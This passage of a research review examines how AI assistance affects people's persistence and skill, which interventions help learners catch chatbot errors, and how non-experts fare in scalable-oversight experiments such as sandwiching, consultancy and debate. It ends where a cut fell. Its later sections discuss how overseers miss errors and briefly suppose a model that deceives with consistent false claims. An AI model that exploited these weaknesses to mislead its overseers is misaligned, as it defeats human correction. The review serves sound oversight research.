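Checking takes effort as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people try less hard after getting help from AI. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each one, some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

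| Last three problems | Solved after having AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because they might not understand fractions. But people with AI could pass this test without understanding fractions. As a result, the group with AI kept 185 of its 191 members, while the other group kept only 120 of 163 and lost more of its weakest members.

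In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before receiving any help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. So the evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

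The loss in the second experiment occurred mainly among the 61% of people with AI access who said they had used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had worked alone. These groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people had again chosen how to use AI.

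Participants were paid the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so they had little reason to persist. A doctor checking a prescription has much more at stake. A paid rater with 15 minutes for a long answer may be closer to the participants' position, although the easy option for a rater is to accept the answer rather than skip it. The experiments also tested people immediately after removing AI, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

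### People who already have the skill

Most students in these studies were learning something for the first time. Experts could instead suffer *deskilling*, the loss of a skill they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious places on the screen during the examination.

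*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI software, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

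Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients may still have differed in other ways. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a longer-term trend could explain the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

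A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterward. After adjustment, the rates before and after AI did not differ significantly in either group.

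The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided performance, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people stop using AI. That would be good news for doctors who lose access to their software for a month, but it is less reassuring for oversight, since people oversee an AI system while they are using it.

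Training with AI may even make people more careful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all performed without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection times were missing for many patients. They may have learned to look more closely because of the frequent alerts during training.

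However, each group had only three doctors. The detection rates are precise because they come from 6,000 patients, but the three doctors who trained with AI could simply have been better.

Colonoscopy software also differs from a chatbot because it only points to a place on the screen, which the doctor still has to examine. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve an equation can get the whole answer without doing any mathematics. The colonoscopy results are therefore better evidence about AI that directs people's attention than about AI that does their work.

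### From reliance to weaker checking and back

The most worrying possibility is that people who rely on AI become worse at checking it, accept more of its errors, and so rely on it even more. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. When AI completes a task in seconds, doing the same task alone starts to feel slow and tiring, so people turn to AI again. Their experiments could not test this, because participants could not go back to AI after losing it.

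Getting answers from AI can leave people less able to work without it, and this is the best-supported part of the argument. The evidence that people with less knowledge miss more errors comes mostly from comparing different people, such as beginners in statistics and engineering students. No study in this literature has followed the same people to see whether losing skills through AI use leads them to accept more of its errors. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but participants answered them only once, shortly after using the assistant.

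There is even less evidence that losing skill makes people rely more on AI. In China, pupils spent less and less time on homework over their first months of using AI. They may have needed more help because they were falling behind, but they may also have become better at getting chatbots to do the work. The strongest pupils were slightly more likely than the weakest to start using AI, and those who did started two to three months earlier. If pupils relied on AI mainly because they were weak, the weakest should have started first.

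The later results from China also show little sign of a worsening loop. The loss in monthly exams levelled off after about six months. The loss after five months of use fell from about 25% of the baseline mean in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Losses also shrank over time among pupils who had started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain the improvement. Strömberg and colleagues think that pupils or teachers may have adapted. A less encouraging possibility is that the loss levelled off because pupils already had a chatbot do nearly all their homework and could hardly rely on it more for homework.

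Fan found no study of general-purpose chatbots that links people's conversations to their later unaided performance on any meaningful scale. Researchers would need people's consent to combine the two kinds of records, and Fan proposes experiments that do so while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. To test whether reliance and weaker checking reinforce each other, researchers would also have to plant errors in the chatbot's answers at the beginning and again months later, and let people choose how much to use it in between.

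## What helps learners check answers better?

Teachers and designers can try to improve checking by changing the chatbot's answers, the learner or the task. A change raises sensitivity (*d′*) if it makes learners better at telling wrong answers from right ones. If it only makes them reject more answers, right and wrong alike, it has shifted their threshold for accepting an answer.

### Shorter answers

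In a second quasi-experiment, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that wrote shorter answers. Learners caught more logical errors but did not consult other resources more often. Shorter answers probably helped with logical errors because a reader can find them by comparing two sentences in the answer, which is easier when there are fewer sentences. A false fact may contradict nothing else in the answer, so the reader has to look it up, and a shorter answer gives no new reason to do that.

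Answers can also be too short to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5. The researchers had put an error in the conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning above it intact. Readers rejected 54% of the wrong medium-length answers, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. They also rejected 19% of the right medium-length answers, compared with 28.5% of the short ones and 20.5% of the long ones, so a general tendency to reject medium-length answers does not explain the result.

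However, each answer came in only one length, so each length group contained about five answers, of which only two or three were wrong. The errors in the medium-length group may have been easier to spot. Even the longest answer was only 150 words long.

### Stating uncertainty

Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The warning was the same for right and wrong answers, so it could not help learners tell them apart. If it worked by lowering trust in all the answers, learners would have adopted fewer right ones too, which may be why they did not clearly learn more.

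People rely much more on answers that are worded confidently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

Stated uncertainty can raise sensitivity, but only if it varies with how likely the answer is to be wrong. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's own confidence. Suppose readers reject 96% of answers that sound unsure and 4% of answers that sound certain. If a chatbot always sounds unsure, they reject 96% of its answers, right or wrong. If it sounds unsure about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, they reject about 59% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones.

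How a system displays its uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty displays at several levels of detail. Showing uncertainty for individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them find errors. Showing it for the relations stated in an answer made people less confident in their own final answers, but they also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

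### Explanations, sources and evidence

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so people's hunches were often wrong.

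| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. When answers came with sources, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Still, they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers and opened a source only 28% of the time. Adding an explanation alongside the sources removed most of the improvement in catching errors.

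Explanations sometimes revealed the error. For example, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictions like this than on wrong answers with no explanation. But only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves.

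The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to poor or invented sources could make an answer look more credible without helping anyone check it, especially since most people in the experiment did not open the links.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested different kinds of help for people checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and they showed different parts of its output to different groups of workers. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

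Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, but this difference was not significant. Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly. But they did significantly worse than workers without help on those it had misjudged, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

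The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The researchers then used its verdict only where it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of workers who had seen the quotations, which raised accuracy to 91.3%. The workers were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they judged only the cases where it was weak. This method requires an AI system whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

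### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru randomly gave about half of their Estonian students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. These students read it for about four minutes, while the others read only a general introduction. Students who read the text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19% in the other group. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell wrong solutions from right ones.

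Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Readers can use that information to decide which answers to doubt, which is much harder if they know only that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer and more practical lesson with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models fail and practised evaluating answers and revising prompts. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

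Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who had not. They also accepted fewer of the good prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but this difference was not significant. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

The workshop also seems to have made false rejections less harmful to pupils' scores. Pupils who had not attended scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Those who had attended scored no lower on average, perhaps because they knew what a replacement had to include.

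Final scores were only slightly higher after the workshop (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so the study is better evidence that they can learn to notice incomplete questions and inadequate answers than that they can learn to notice false statements.

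### Practice at finding errors

Practice may teach people what errors look like if they find out afterward which answers were wrong. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode that gives students code with deliberate, subtle mistakes to review. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LFTutor, which teaches people to recognise logical fallacies by asking them questions. A test of whether such training helps people tell sound answers from flawed ones would have to include both, since students could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

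The workers in Jain and colleagues' study seem to have improved with experience. Without AI, they judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. By then the quotations no longer helped, and workers who saw the AI's full output did worse than those who worked without AI. Each round drew on the same pool of workers but not necessarily the same people, so part of the improvement may have come from better workers returning.

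Practice with an AI system that helps make the judgment can instead weaken people's own judgment. The MIT Media Lab describes a study in which people judged whether news items were real or fake, sometimes with help from AI. By the fourth week, they were worse at judging new items alone than at the start. They still recognised real news about as well as before but missed more of the fake items. If they had only become more trusting, they would also have accepted more of the real news, so they had become less able to tell real from fake.

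### Learning the subject first

Learners need some knowledge of a subject to benefit from many of these remedies. According to *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students could evaluate ChatGPT's answers adequately within the limits of their knowledge. Those who knew less struggled to tell complete answers from answers that contained no errors but missed the main point.

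Kubsch relates checking answers to signal detection. Readers' sensitivity to errors depends on what they already know, while their threshold for doubting an answer depends on how far they trust the source. Knowledge is necessary, but readers who trust a fluent answer too much may ignore a contradiction with something they know.

Teaching students the basic principles of a topic, such as the conservation of energy, before they ask a chatbot about it may help them check its answers. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing students who already differed in knowledge. To test this directly, researchers could teach the principles to a random half of a class, then count how many chatbot errors and how many right answers each half rejects.

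### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Learners who answer a question first can compare their answer with the chatbot's. How much this helps depends on how often they are right. Suppose a question has four options, and a student rejects the chatbot's answer whenever it differs from her own. Suppose also that her mistakes are independent of the chatbot's and spread evenly over the wrong options.

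| Student's own accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 40% |
| 30% | 77% | 70% |
| 25% (guessing) | 75% | 75% |

A student who is right 60% of the time gets useful information from disagreeing with the chatbot. One who guesses also rejects most wrong answers, but she rejects right answers just as often.

The trainee teachers in Suárez and González's study spent about 75 minutes on the electric field problem in small groups before asking a chatbot. Even when students had solved at least part of the problem, a chatbot answer that differed from theirs was not always wrong. One student did not accept a correct solution because it used vectors in a way the class had not. For students who had not solved the problem, comparing their work with the chatbot's answer mainly showed what they did not understand, such as how to choose variables or interpret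 the components.

Two of the eight students who had solved some or all of the problem did not accept the chatbot's solution, compared with two of the other twelve. Every student attempted the problem first, so the study cannot show whether doing so made them more cautious or better at checking.

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which such measures, for example requiring people to make an initial decision, reduced over-reliance. Kubsch objects that the protection ends when learners leave the system that requires it. A student who answers first only because the school's software requires it may not do so with a chatbot at home.

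### Tutors that step in after a mistake

An AI tutor can give hints instead of the solution, so that learners have to work it out. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, this avoided most of the harm of unrestricted GPT-4, but pupils learned no more than they would have without AI. Students may also ignore this kind of help. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,490 chats and found that in practice students followed a tutor's guidance much less than standard tests of AI tutors assume.

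*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a similar result from Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo. Pupils engaged with the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. Asher and colleagues therefore tested a tutor that started a conversation after every attempt, so learners did not have to ask for help. They recruited 400 American adults who could not yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three practice problems.

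In one problem, a rectangular yard had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side of length *x*. One participant left out that whole side and wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant corrected the equation to 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. Participants in the other groups saw the correct equation after each attempt, with or without an explanation.

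The tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes (64%). On a later test of the same skills, these participants scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who had received explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant, and they did no better on questions beyond the practised skills. Their sessions averaged 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups, so the extra time may explain some of the gain.

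Participants who had the tutor also felt 0.52 standard deviations better prepared for the test. Their confidence rose about twice as much as their scores, which could be a problem if they later overestimate how well they can check an answer.

The experiment did not test whether people could catch a tutor's errors, because the participants were correcting their own mistakes and the researchers had given the tutor the right equations. Such tutoring could still help with that indirectly, because people who can set up an equation themselves can compare it with a chatbot's.

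### Advice to be more sceptical

Advising novices to be more sceptical of chatbots, as teachers often do, can do more harm than good. To catch 90% of errors just by being more sceptical, the Estonian students, with a *d′* of about 0.5, would have to reject about 78% of right answers. The engineering students, with a *d′* of about 2.2, would have to reject only about 18%.

If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the Estonian students would reject 45 of the wrong answers and about 744 of the right ones. They would then have to find the right answers themselves, which they managed in the experiment for only about a third of the wrong solutions they rejected. At that rate, they would end up with the right answer to about 47% of the questions, compared with 95% if they accepted every answer.

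With a reliable textbook or a teacher, the same students could correct every wrong answer they rejected, leaving only five errors. But they would have to look up 789 of the 1,000 answers, so the chatbot would save them little work.

Scepticism is still sensible when errors are common or harmful and checking takes little effort. Learners who accept almost everything may also be too reluctant to doubt an answer. But it would be more useful to teach them how to check an answer, for example by opening the source or testing a formula on a simple case, than to tell them to trust chatbots less.

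### Which remedies raise sensitivity?

Some of the experiments measured both how often people rejected good material and how often they rejected bad material, so their results can be roughly compared. The rejection rate in the table is the average of these two rates. A negative *d′* means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

| Remedy | Rejection rate without it | Rejection rate with it | *d′* without it | *d′* with it |
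|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 27% | 29% | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 45% | 42% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Explanations (Kim and colleagues) | 27% | 20% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Medium-length instead of long answers (Friedman and colleagues) | 26% | 37% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Two-hour workshop, judging prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 27% | 37% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
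| Short text about AI (Puppart and Aru) | 32% | 44% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Jain and colleagues use "rejecting" to mean disagreeing with the AI fact-checker's verdict, which these workers did not see. Their *d′* may slightly overstate the benefit, because overall accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points.

The best evidence for improving people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity) is for sources and quotations. These give people information that can contradict a wrong answer and support a right one, and they barely changed how often people rejected answers overall. The gains from medium-length answers and the workshop are less certain, because the answer-length experiment was very small and the workshop's effect on *d′* was not statistically significant.

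Constant expressions of uncertainty and short texts about AI mainly make learners reject more answers, whether right or wrong, while explanations mainly make them accept more. Puppart and Aru's text may even have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although with only 36 students this could be chance. Answering the question themselves first should help learners tell right from wrong if they know enough to be right fairly often. For other learners, teaching the subject is more promising, but it takes longer, and researchers haven't yet measured how many more chatbot errors it helps them catch.

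## How well do non-experts judge stronger systems in oversight experiments?

An overseer is useful only if the answers they approve are more reliable than unchecked ones. Scalable oversight researchers test this by giving non-experts hard questions and help from a more capable AI system, then comparing the results with how the people and the system each do alone. The help usually makes people more accurate. But when the system was right 75% of the time, people who questioned it or researched its answers did no better than someone who accepted every answer.

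### People and a chatbot together

Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, with a chatbot that is weak by current standards. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could question the chatbot as much as they liked. One group worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions from high school to professional level. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, which is not enough time to read the story.

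On the exam questions, people got 57% right by themselves, and so did the chatbot. Together they got 75%. On the stories, people got 49% by themselves, the chatbot got 59%, and together they got 77%. More elaborate prompting raised the chatbot's own scores to 66% and 67%, but people working with it still scored about 10 percentage points higher.

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did better unaided than the chatbot and so could hardly count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Real overseers don't get this feedback. The feedback seems to have helped little, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task.

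Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. The researchers pooled the four participants' judgments by multiplying the probabilities they gave each answer. The pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 exam questions, but the group was right on only 81% of them. Multiplying probabilities makes sense only if people's errors are independent, but these participants had all consulted the same chatbot.

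### Keeping the answers they knew

People might score higher than a chatbot without noticing its mistakes. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of this experiment in *Confirmation bias*. Participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best on questions where they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer.

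People also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern is not evidence that questioning the chatbot did harm. But a simple calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Working alone, the participant gets

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 57%.

Now suppose the participant keeps the answers they know and accepts the chatbot's answer to everything else, where it is right 57% of the time. The result is

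0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%.

Both figures match the experiment, even though this hypothetical participant never checks the chatbot's answers. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the chatbot does equally well on the questions they can and can't answer. Both assumptions favor the hypothetical participant, so the real participants may also have done some checking.

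This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *a*, the person's gain over the model is *k*(1 − *a*). When *k* is 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, but only 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. There is no gain if the model correctly answers every question the person knows the answer to.

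The story results are better evidence that participants checked the chatbot's answers. Conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy there, and participants could not simply rely on what they knew, because they had not had time to read the story. Some asked the chatbot for a quotation that contained the answer. Others took a distinctive word from its reply, such as "Jupiter", and searched the story for it. This worked because they had the story and could understand the right passage once they found it.

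### Questioning GPT-3.5

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants could seldom rely on their own knowledge. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, although one passage in the longer version of the paper names GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

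Participants got 55% of the questions right before the chat and 71% afterward. Their final score was still significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting GPT-3.5's original answers. The researchers had expected people to do better than the model.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, like a debate with one turn each. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but did not improve significantly more than the others. They did do significantly better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, apparently without doing worse on the rest. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

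GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong in one case for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer in that case. The participants' overall accuracy implies that they failed to accept about 18% of its right answers. These figures give a *d′* of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 for the Estonian students who judged solutions to maths puzzles.

Even the 37.5% overstates how many errors people caught. In 20 of the 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer, so participants had no error to catch. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false claims are consistent with one another, or one that is good at deceiving people.

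The paper also reports Brier scores, for which lower is better. Participants who had read both arguments scored 0.376 and the others 0.329. The researchers do not state which form of the score they used, but they probably added the squared errors for both options, which doubles every score. In the usual form, even a person who was right 69% of the time and completely certain of every answer would score 0.31, better than either group. Halving the reported figures gives 0.19 and 0.16, both better than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50%.

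Recchia and colleagues explain that the group with slightly higher accuracy had the worse score because the other participants trusted GPT-3.5 more, and it was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same trust would have made those participants' score worse.

### Looking for confirmation

Students can usually open a textbook, so banning outside sources makes checking artificially hard. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people do research. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final estimates.

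Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by one word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up both words. This is a sensible check, but many of its suggestions were less useful. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would probably point a non-expert in a helpful direction.

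Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without them got 74%. So after about 20 minutes of research per question, neither group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to conclude that seeing the answers made people less accurate, but good researchers could evidently solve most of these questions.

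The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. If an answer about evidence law contains several true statements and one false step, a reader who confirms the true statements can easily come to trust the conclusion too. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

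Some increase in confidence is reasonable when research turns up no contradiction. How much depends on whether the research would have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 80% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on right ones. Someone who finds nothing against the answer should then be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

confident in it. If research would expose only 20% of wrong answers, the figure is

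0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

A non-expert reading about surgery for 20 minutes may well miss most mistakes, so finding nothing should hardly change their mind.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Websites may have supported some of the wrong answers and could have misled even people who had never seen GPT-4's answer. To test this, researchers would have to compare how confident people became in the same wrong answers depending on whether they saw them first. Participants were not wholly uncritical, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But confidence in wrong answers rose even among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right.

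### The deference baseline as a test

An oversight method that raises people's accuracy from 55% to 71% still leaves them less accurate than if they had simply accepted the model's answers, which would give 75%. This deference baseline rises as models improve, so a method that beats it today may fall below it with the next model.

Other research suggests that people often fall short of this baseline when the AI system is better at the task than they are. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat either alone when people were better at the task, but it usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better, as is by definition the case in oversight of stronger systems.

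Many oversight experiments avoid this test through their design. In standard consultancy, researchers tell the AI system which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one, so a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time, which is easy to beat. In *open consultancy*, the AI system argues for whichever answer it prefers, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people using an oversight method had outperformed people using open consultancy with a leading model.

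A judge who scores below the deference baseline, the accuracy of always accepting the model's answer, can still be useful, because missing an error can do more harm than rejecting a right answer. Judges who catch some errors would also provide some protection if a reliable model began to mislead its users, whereas the accuracy of someone who always accepts its answers would fall with the model's. The baseline therefore tests whether people improve on the current model's answers, but it is a poor guide to how well they would cope with a model that had become dishonest.

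### Debates about a hidden text

Carro and colleagues review the early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Short debates about the same collection of stories that Bowman and colleagues used did not help readers answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that longer debates worked better than consultancy, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments reached up to 88% accuracy.

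In both of these successful experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. This was a practical way to make the debaters more knowledgeable than the judge, but it also made it easy for them to help, because the judge could evaluate the evidence and only lacked access to it. For example, if the question is why a character left a party, a debater can quote the sentence that gives the reason, and the judge will understand it at once.

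A student with a difficult proof can see every line but still cannot tell whether the proof is valid. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than when they answered the question directly. The successes with hidden texts are therefore good evidence that debate can reveal missing information, but weaker evidence that it helps people judge reasoning that is too difficult for them.

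Khan and colleagues also found that judges who relied on a single consultant became less accurate as the consultant became more capable, because they agreed with it more often and it was defending the wrong answer half the time.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People rarely judge an important question with an open mind. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted as both debaters in some sessions and as a single consultant in others. It had sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

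| Judges' views | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. Consultancy made judges with mainstream views less accurate, and debate was significantly better than consultancy only for those judges.

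The sceptical judges started almost as accurate as the others, so their general views had not misled them much on these claims. The results for judges who started with a wrong answer show more directly whether debate corrects mistakes. After a debate, 61.5% of those with low confidence in their wrong answer switched to the right one, compared with 33.3% of those with high confidence.

The consultancy sessions show how easily a capable adviser can mislead people. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Judges did respond to the truth to some extent, since they switched 75% of the time when they were wrong and the consultant was right.

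Across all consultancy sessions, judges rejected about 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 rejected answers at almost the same rates, although the tasks and models were different. The consultant was right about half the time, so the judges, who were right 60% of the time, did better than if they had always agreed with it. With a consultant that was right 75% of the time, the same rejection rates would have made them right about 72% of the time, and they would have done better to accept every answer. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments about whether people add anything to a single adviser comes from how often the adviser was right.

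Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively. If these are ordinary Brier scores, as they appear to be, judges' stated confidence was less informative than always saying 50% after consultancy, and only slightly more informative after debate.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

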